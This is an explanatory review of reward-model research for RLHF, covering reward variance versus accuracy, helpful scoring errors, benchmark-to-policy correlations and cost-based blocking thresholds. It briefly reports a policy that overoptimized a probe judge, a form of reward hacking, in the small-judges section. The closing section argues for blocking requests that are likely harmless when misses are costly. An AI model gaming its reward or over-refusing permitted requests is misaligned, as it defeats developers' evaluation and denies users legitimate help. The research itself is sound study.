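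The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too. The policy therefore stays in a nearly flat region of the objective for a long time.

For a policy with a separate logit for every output, as in the example, the proof gives a stronger bound with an exponent of −1/2. The compressed scores have 10,000 times less variance than the exact ones, so this bound grows by a factor of 100, which matches the actual slowdown. Both results guarantee that training is slow when variance is low, but not that it is fast when variance is high. High variance can also speed up training toward the wrong outputs.

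### Why perfect accuracy guarantees nothing

A second theorem by Razin and colleagues generalizes the table. For any initial policy, they construct a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly but takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, because all its scores lie in a tiny interval. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains the policy quickly. It gives one good output a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in reverse order. It correctly ranks only the pairs that include the good output, so with 1,000 outputs its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. The training time is at most proportional to 1 divided by the initial probability of the good output.

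The full theorem covers almost any two accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly. A developer cannot tell from accuracy alone which kind a given reward model is.

Multiplying all the compressed scores by 100 works in the example, but developers usually normalize scores already, and one factor for all prompts cannot help a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. In real training, the policy also learns from a few sampled answers per prompt, so its gradient estimates are noisy, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the signal. Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the scores in preliminary experiments, and it did not change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers, or sampling more answers per prompt.

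### The best reward model depends on the policy

Because reward variance depends on what the policy is likely to produce, the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. Suppose a programming task has two equally good solutions, one in Python and one in Rust. One reward model gives the Python solution a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for the Rust solution. A policy writes the Python solution 20% of the time and the Rust solution once in a million attempts. Its reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second, so only the first can train it in a reasonable time. If the two probabilities were swapped, the second reward model would be better.

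Razin and colleagues proved a general version in which the two groups of policies start with the same average true reward. They also tested the idea with four public reward models and several small language models, using ArmoRM's reward as the simulated ground truth. The table shows how much this reward rose during two epochs of training, averaged over three runs. The researchers fine-tuned the first two policies, and Meta fine-tuned the third.

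| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model came first for each of the smaller policies, although the lead on Pythia-1B was within the variation between runs. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first on all three larger policies, which have about 3 billion parameters each, though one of its leads was negligible. In these tests, changing the policy therefore sometimes changed which reward model came first.

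RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models and never produced the largest rise in true reward. High variance made training fast, but much of the change in the policies did not increase true reward.

### The Pythia-2.8B experiment

To vary accuracy and reward variance, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM, using about 33,000 prompts. The reward models differed in the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining prompts kept their answers from UltraFeedback, a public data set of answers written by other models.

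A sixth reward model multiplies ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. Every pair stays in the right order, so the accuracy is 100%, but the policy learns almost nothing from those prompts. A comparison run used ArmoRM's own scores. Each set of scores was normalized with a single mean and standard deviation across 5,000 sampled answers, so the differences in variance below do not come from the choice of units.

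| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Engineered, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then trained the policy with RLOO on about 8,000 other prompts, three times per reward model. The true reward rose much more slowly with the engineered model than with less accurate models. In the first two epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM's score directly.

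Across the six reward models, the true gain after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. The average of reward variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940. With only six data points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of a correlation than of its size.

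The negative correlations partly reflect the engineered model, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and reward gain can change with the choice of reward models. Among the five trained models, reward variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so those five alone cannot show which of the two made training faster. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the engineered model and from the slow start with ArmoRM itself.

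The link between variance and true gain was weaker in four repetitions with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Combined measure and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
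| Pythia-1B, other simulated ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, other normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |

Reward variance was a good predictor of how fast the proxy reward rose in most of these experiments, consistent with the theorem. It was a much poorer predictor of the true gain unless the researchers also considered accuracy. In the third experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance did little to distinguish them.

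The high-variance models lost some of their advantage with longer training, because the true reward leveled off sooner under them and could fall through overoptimization. More accurate models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy. The longer the planned run, the more reason a developer has to favor accuracy over high variance.

The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small updates, and those about accuracy and the choice of policy also assume a separate logit for each output. The experiments drop all these assumptions, using real language models, two sampled answers per prompt and the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the size of each update to the recent size of the gradients. Adam would undo much of the effect of compressing all scores equally, but it cannot restore the missing signal on particular prompts. But the policies have at most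 about 3 billion parameters, and the experiments use a reward model in place of human judgment throughout.

### Errors that help

If the distances between scores matter, a wrong score can train a policy better than the right one. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises, instead of treating every error as harmful.

| Effect | Error | What happens in training |
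|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output scores higher than the best one | The policy can move toward the bad output |
| Harmful | A bad but likely output gets a middling score | The policy lingers on it |
| Benign | The wrong score is below the policy's initial average | The output generally loses probability anyway |
| Benign | The initial policy hardly ever produces the output | The error has little influence |
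| Beneficial | A middling output, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | The policy does not linger on it |

The categories follow from the rule for changing logits. The rule lowers the logit of any output with a below-average score, so how far the reward model underestimates such an output matters little unless it was the best one. The rule also multiplies each output's advantage by its probability, so an unlikely output has little influence.

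An error on an unlikely output can be harmless in a short training run but harmful in a long one, which is why the rare errors in the previous section eventually dominated training. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed training time, and in the simplest case each additional unit of time reduces the permitted initial probability by a factor of about 22,000.

### How a middling output holds training back

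The beneficial error is the least intuitive of the five. Shang and colleagues illustrate it with a best output worth 1, a middling output worth 0.8, and bad outputs worth −1. Suppose there is one bad output, and the policy initially produces the best output 1% of the time and each of the other two 49.5% of the time. The average reward is −0.089, so at the start the logits change at these rates:

- best output: 0.01 × (1 + 0.089) = 0.011
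- middling output: 0.495 × (0.8 + 0.089) = 0.440
- bad output: 0.495 × (−1 + 0.089) = −0.451

The middling output's logit rises 40 times as fast as the best output's because the policy produces the middling output much more often. Soon the policy produces it almost every time, and the probability of the best output falls to about 0.03%. By then the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output's reward is only 0.2 higher and it hardly ever appears, so progress nearly stops. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the best output takes about 17,000 units of training time to reach a probability of 50%.

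Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the middling output a score of −1. Only the best output is then above average, and it reaches 50% after about 36 units. At that point the policy still gives the bad output a quarter of the time, and its average true value is 0.45, compared with 0.79 for the policy trained on correct scores. The policy trained on the wrong score overtakes the other at about 38 units, so a developer who has to stop training before then would do better with the correct scores.

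Choosing the scores with the higher initial reward variance would be a mistake here. The variance is 0.81 with the correct scores and 0.04 with the wrong ones, but the correct scores train the policy more slowly because their variance collapses later, when the policy has settled on the middling output. Shang and colleagues make the same observation about their theorem, which proves that the delay from correct scores can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

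The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs that share no features, so raising one output's logit has no direct effect on another's. In a language model, similar answers share features. Shang and colleagues show that if the middling and best outputs are similar enough, learning the middling one may not hinder learning the best one and can even be necessary for it. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay gets worse. A half-finished proof that continues naturally into a complete one may therefore deserve credit, while a shortcut that leads away from the full solution may not.

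### Partial credit for following instructions

When a task has several checkable requirements, developers can reward an answer for each requirement it meets or only for meeting all of them. Shang and colleagues tested both rewards with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. They added two constraints to ordinary prompts, such as requiring the response to start with a verb, and used the same pair throughout each data set. They then trained the model with GRPO under each reward. The first gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the second gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

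When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the policy meets the easy constraint 60% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.325. Answers that meet only the easy constraint make up 57% of the total and score 0.5, which is above average, so training makes them more common. Their combined effect on training, measured as frequency times reward above average, is 0.57 × 0.175 = 0.10, five times that of fully correct answers (0.03 × 0.675 = 0.02). With the all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.03, and only fully correct answers score above it.

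The all-or-nothing reward also has a weakness, because if every answer in a GRPO group fails, all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. At a success rate of 3%, 78% of groups of eight would contain no fully correct answer, and at one success in 10,000, more than 99.9% would contain none. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues that solved this problem by starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards. Shang and colleagues also found some unequal pairs of constraints that the model learned quickly with partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. The initial success rates are therefore a useful warning sign, but they are not enough to determine which reward to use.

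These experiments relax the theorem's assumptions by using a real language model, many prompts and sampled answers. They are still small, and a program can check every requirement. Learned reward models are harder to correct in this way because a developer rarely knows which outputs are middling. However, Shang and colleagues did use their categories to design accuracy measures that ignore some errors unlikely to do harm.

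### Small judges and saturated scores

A reward model's variance can also disappear because it gives nearly every answer the highest score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this in a test of models that grade answers to science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Most of the judges were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One was a generative judge, which writes out its verdicts.

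The researchers used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, and GPT-4o graded the results. The accuracy column shows how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o's labels on fixed answers, measured by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. The last column shows the average standard deviation of rewards within groups of four answers to the same question, for the three judges the researchers checked.

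| Judge | Accuracy (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score | Spread within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 |
| Generative, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training. The 8B probe judged fixed answers most accurately but trained the worst policy, and its scores were nearly constant within each group. The 1.7B probe trained the best policy. The generative judge's scores had the largest spread but were much less accurate, and its policy came second, so neither accuracy nor spread alone determined the outcome.

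Xie and colleagues suggest saturation only as a possible explanation, and the evidence for it is limited. They examined eight groups per judge and trained one policy with each judge. The final scores come from 100 questions, and the 95% intervals for the 1.7B and 8B probes overlap slightly (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575). The probes used in training were also fitted to fewer labels than the probes in the accuracy test, so their accuracy may have differed.

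GRPO commonly divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which would scale even a spread of 0.0005 up to normal size. With this normalization, the updates would have been large enough, but they would have followed score differences that may have been mostly noise.

The researchers measured the spread at the end of training, when the 8B probe's average reward was 1.000 but GPT-4o scored the policy at 0.506. By then, the policy may have learned to produce whatever the probe scored highly. One answer that GPT-4o scored at zero contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. The constant scores could therefore be a result of overoptimization instead of the cause of poor training. Scoring the initial policy's answers with the probe would help to distinguish these explanations, because that policy had not yet adapted to the probe.

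## How well reward-model benchmarks predict the final policy

Theory shows that training a policy with an accurate reward model can give poor results, but not how often this happens in practice. To measure this, researchers use each of several reward models to produce a policy by the same method, then compare the models' benchmark scores with the quality of the policies. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no consistent relationship and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises. The Pearson correlation is calculated from the values themselves, and the Spearman correlation only from their ranks.

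Published correlations between reward-model accuracy and policy quality range from below zero to 0.87. Much of this variation comes from how researchers used the reward models and which ones they compared.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used PPO with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained each reward model for varying lengths of time, which produced accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used three other reward models to grade the trained policies.

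On all three tasks, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. During training, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

This is weak evidence that higher accuracy does harm. If 20 reward models produced equally good policies and the top score were due to luck, the most accurate reward model would produce the top-scoring policy only 5% of the time. A small benefit from accuracy would raise that chance only slightly. The graders were also only 70% to 78% accurate, little better than the best reward models in the experiment, so some of the differences between policies may reflect the graders' errors.

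### Ten reward models with flipped labels

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reports correlations from the label-flipping experiment described earlier. Each of ten reward models served in turn as the simulated ground truth for the other nine, which makes 90 combinations. The prompts came from RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. The researchers measured a policy's quality by dividing its gain in true reward by the gain of a policy optimized directly for the ground truth.

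Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers also checked how the policy of the most accurate reward model ranked among the nine policies. They gave it 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It averaged 0.63 points for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while a random choice would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy was therefore much better than guessing, but often missed the best reward model.

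The researchers then varied the test set to see what makes accuracy more predictive:

- **Type of prompt:** For best-of-n, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with performance on math prompts, while accuracy on other types of prompt had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO, the correlation between math accuracy and math performance was only 0.15.
- **Wording of the prompts:** As GPT-4o rewrote a growing share of the test prompts, the correlation with PPO results fell steadily. Paraphrasing had less effect on the correlation with best-of-n results.
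- **Source of the answers:** Using only answers from the initial policy raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.
- **Quality of the answers:** For best-of-n, the most predictive comparisons were between middling and poor answers. For PPO, they were between good and middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward good answers.
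- **Answers per prompt:** Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed number of human comparisons, the extra answers helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

Calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies, barely correlated with policy quality (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). The best-of-n result makes sense because doubling every score changes the Bradley-Terry probabilities but not which answer scores highest.

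### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human judgments instead of a simulated ground truth. They chose popular reward models with high RewardBench scores because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Each reward model labeled data for DPO, and Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained policies.

The researchers also built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users on pairs of answers, and 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which a program can check for correctness. PPE scores correlated with the policies' ratings at 0.77, and accuracy on the human votes was the best single predictor of them. The two reward models with the highest accuracy on those votes, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, also produced the two highest-rated policies. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

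Frick and colleagues put each reward model's scores in six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, on a common scale. Scores near the bottom of each reward model's range had a correlation of 0.80 with the final policy's performance, compared with 0.77 for average scores. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak. With nine reward models, though, the difference could easily be chance.

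PPE had two advantages in this comparison. Its human votes, the final ratings and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts all came from the same website. The researchers also tried dozens of combinations of measures and prompt categories. With nine reward models, correlations between unrelated measures would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the highest of many correlations is likely to be too high. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, although overall accuracy was an obvious measure to try from the start.

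### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, on a much larger scale. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as math, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of the answers it picked.

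RewardBench 2 mostly asks a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four, which resembles best-of-n with n = 4. The choice of language model also contributed to the correlation of 0.87. Stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer who uses best-of-n with a strong policy should therefore expect a weaker correlation.

### The 17 PPO runs

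The researchers used 17 reward models separately to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Three of the reward models were deliberately made bad by training them on flipped preferences. The worst scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below the 25 expected from guessing, and training with it lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

The published scores allow us to calculate how the correlation depends on which reward models we include.

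| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the worst one | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without the three bad ones | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only those matched to the policy and its training prompts | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

A single sabotaged reward model accounts for most of the positive correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance after PPO. Among the 14 reward models that a developer might seriously consider, those with higher benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies after PPO, although the same 14 models' scores still had a correlation of 0.66 with best-of-16 performance.

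The last row covers nine reward models built from the policy or a later version of it and trained on preference data with prompts similar to those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Two of the reward models had the same starting model, data and settings, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, so most of the differences among the nine policies may be noise.

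For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from runs across several training settings. If a policy improved and then collapsed, its reported score shows only the improvement. Their results therefore don't show whether higher-scoring reward models are better at preventing overoptimization in long runs.

### The lineage effect

The negative correlation comes mainly from three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both derive from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but Malik and colleagues treat them as separate lineages because different developers trained them to be assistants. The table compares reward models trained for one epoch with the same learning rate. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are preference datasets, and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu dataset.

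| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the Tulu data, changing the starting model from Tulu to Llama raised the benchmark score by 9.4 points but lowered the PPO result by 3.1. With both the Tulu and Skywork data, the same change lowered the PPO result by 5.9 points, which removed nearly all the benefit of training. The gap remained when the researchers reduced the KL penalty. Replacing the Tulu data with Skywork data had a smaller effect, raising the benchmark score by 5.6 points and lowering the PPO result by 1.0.

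A different accuracy benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. All of these benchmarks gave the Llama-based reward models high scores.

It is unclear why lineage matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer answers from the model they were built from. If a reward model favored all the policy's answers equally, the preference would cancel out when they were compared. But a reward model built from Llama might pull the policy toward Llama's style, which could raise the score without improving the answers. Best-of-16 would limit this effect because it can only choose among answers the policy already gives.

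The lineage effect may not apply to other training methods. When Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, InternLM2-7B-Reward, a reward model from a different family, led to a rating of 1204, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family, led to 1176. The reward models also differed in their training data, so the comparison cannot rule out a smaller lineage effect.

### Generative and rubric-based reward models

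Several studies from 2026 examine generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing only a number. *R-Align* used such models to train Qwen3-8B and evaluated the resulting policies on eight tests of math, science, coding and conversation. The reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average scores.

The paper proposes a stricter measure, which counts a verdict as correct only if the reward model also gives the right reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and compared the reward models' reasons with them. Scores on this measure correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96.

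The contrast between accuracy and the stricter measure depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed during training. RRM-32B was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks, but on one of them 59% of its correct verdicts had the wrong reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have contributed to the difference in outcome. The analysis appears to cover seven reward models, and *R-Align* lists the final scores of the other six policies. Among these, accuracy correlates with policy quality at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter measure at 0.81 to 0.92. Accuracy's poor result in the full analysis therefore comes largely from its failure to predict one collapse.

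*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows that the length of training can change which reward model produces the better policy. The researchers trained policies with generative reward models of 4 billion parameters, some specially trained to judge answers and others used off the shelf. Another model rated the policies on a scale like Chatbot Arena's. With reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy trained with the specialized one peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf one was rated 542. The specialized reward model would therefore be the better choice for a developer who kept the best checkpoint, but not for one who used the policy from step 460. In a separate experiment with intermediate versions of a reward model, the version with the highest accuracy on fixed comparisons did not necessarily train the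 best policy.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognize what an individual user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that followed the user's personal rubric and another that deliberately ignored it. Human graders gave both kinds high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. On the personal rubric, the answers that followed it averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and those that ignored it about 1.5. The most accurate reward model picked the answer that followed the rubric on at most 76% of the questions in any subject area.

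Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts both best-of-n and PPO results significantly better than earlier personalization benchmarks. They graded the final answers with the same kind of personal rubric that defined a good answer in the benchmark. Like the PPE result, this suggests that accuracy is more predictive when the benchmark and the final evaluation define quality the same way.

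Accuracy predicted policy quality less well in the rubric experiment described in the previous section, where the most accurate judge produced the worst policy. The correlation between the two was about −0.2, but five judges are too few to establish even its direction. None of these studies varied the accuracy of programs that check answers, such as code tests or checks of final answers in math, so their correlations apply only to learned reward models.

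### The results compared

| Study | Reward models | Use | Judge of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Three tasks, varied accuracy | PPO | Three other reward models | Not reported; moderate accuracy did best |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | Best-of-n | Simulated ground truth | 0.75 |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | PPO | Simulated ground truth | 0.61 |
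| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 for PPE; negative for RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven skill tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine skill tests | 0.72; −0.72 without the three bad ones |
| *R-Align* | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

### Narrow ranges of quality

A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ. Height predicts success in basketball across the whole population, but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let R be the correlation in a broad group, and let u be the standard deviation of benchmark scores in a narrower group divided by that in the broad one. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

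R·u / √(1 − R² + R²·u²)

RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance. Under the range-restriction formula, that correlation would fall to 0.66 in a group of reward models with half the spread in benchmark scores, and to 0.40 in a group with a quarter of the spread. It falls because the reward models differ less from one another, even though the benchmark predicts each one's result as precisely as before.

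The range-restriction formula fits the best-of-16 results in the 17-model comparison well. Leaving out the three bad reward models reduces the spread of benchmark scores to 36% of its original size. The formula predicts that this will lower the correlation from 0.92 to 0.64, and the actual correlation is 0.66. For PPO, the formula predicts a fall from 0.72 to 0.35, but the actual correlation is −0.72. Range restriction can weaken a correlation but cannot reverse it, so the reversal needs another explanation, such as lineage.

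Range restriction may also have weakened the RewardBench correlation in Frick and colleagues' experiment, because they chose reward models that already scored high on it, but it cannot explain why the correlation was negative. Developers may have tuned their reward models to do well on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found signs of such tuning when they compared scores on the old and new benchmarks, which agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained.

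Benchmark accuracy may not correlate strongly with the gain from training, even when the reward models' scores vary widely. Shang and colleagues chose 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and found a correlation below 0.4.

### Small samples

Most of these studies compare only a few reward models. The table shows approximate 95% intervals, calculated with a standard formula that assumes normally distributed scores and independent reward models.

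| Result | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| PPE, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO, matched reward models | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| *R-Align*, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |

The last three intervals overlap, so the apparent conflict between these studies could be partly chance. With an observed correlation of 0.77, Frick and colleagues would have needed about 21 reward models for the interval to start at 0.5. The intervals are too narrow if the reward models share a developer, starting model or data, because similar models provide less independent evidence. The 90 combinations in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* have the same problem, since they come from only ten reward models.

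### Different judges

A simulated ground truth can make accuracy look more useful than it is. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the judge and the other reward models started from the same model and differed mainly in which labels the researchers had flipped. Random flips produce errors closer to the noise in the normal-noise model, where higher accuracy always leads to better selection. Real reward models also have systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers. If the judge has the same preference, neither the accuracy test nor the final evaluation will reveal it.

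Human votes avoid this problem but reflect voters' own preferences. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for answer style, their correlation with reward models' accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while correctness scores predicted the ratings as well as before. Part of the original correlation therefore came from reward models giving higher scores to the style voters preferred.

A more accurate reward model can also make the policy better at some skills and worse at others. In *R-Align*, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model to give correct verdicts raised its pairwise accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with the more accurate model scored higher on all three conversation tests than the policy trained with the original, but lower on math, science, coding and instruction following. Its average over all eight tests was 57.6, compared with 58.1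 for the other policy. The more accurate reward model was therefore better for a developer who cares mostly about conversation, but not for one who cares about all eight tests equally.

### Selection compared with training

The clearest evidence that benchmarks predict selection and training results differently comes from studies that used the same reward models for both. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO training. Among Malik and colleagues' 14 decent reward models, it was 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. A narrow range of scores or a small sample can't fully explain these gaps, because those limits applied to both methods.

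Best-of-n sampling and reward-model benchmarks both have the reward model choose from a fixed set of answers. In PPO, the policy keeps changing, and the gaps between scores affect how fast it learns. Razin and colleagues found that reward variance predicted early gains better than accuracy did. Their comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model designed to make the policy learn slowly.

Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment falls between the two, because the reward models scored only the initial policy's answers, not those of the policy as it changed. Their correlation of 0.77 is therefore better evidence about choosing a reward model to label data than about choosing one for PPO, as they acknowledge.

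### What choosing by benchmark score costs

A developer chooses one reward model, so the regret from that choice matters more than the correlation across all of them. Among Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score also gave the best result for best-of-16, so choosing it had zero regret. For PPO, the same choice led to a policy that averaged 54.5, while the best policy averaged 60.7, a regret of 6.2 points. A random choice among the 14 decent reward models would have averaged 58.8, which is 4.3 points better than following the benchmark.

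If the developer had first limited the choice to the nine matched reward models, picking the highest-scoring one would have led to an average of 59.8, a regret of only 0.9 points. Some of that regret is probably due to luck in the best run. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the top reward model's training recipe to build a new one that fits their own policy and prompts, rather than download the top model and use it for PPO.

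The benchmark was still useful for rejecting bad reward models. The three sabotaged ones scored lowest, and none raised the policy's average above 56.4, while every matched reward model that scored at least 49.8 raised it to 59.5 or more. The weak correlation between accuracy and policy quality therefore applies to choosing among good reward models for policy training, not to rejecting very bad ones or to best-of-n, where the correlation was 0.87.

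## Thresholds: when a score triggers an action

Choosing the best of several answers or reward models requires only a ranking. Alignment pipelines also compare single scores with a cutoff to decide whether to block a request, drop a training document, accept a model judge's verdict or release a finished model. These decisions depend on the size of the score as well as the order.

### A cutoff based on the costs of errors

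Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative), and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and answering it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the system should block a request even if it is 99% likely to be harmless.

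Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the rule and notes that the ratio between the harm of unnecessary treatment and the harm of a missed disease is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. For an AI system, the developer usually sets the ratio, although the errors mostly affect other people.

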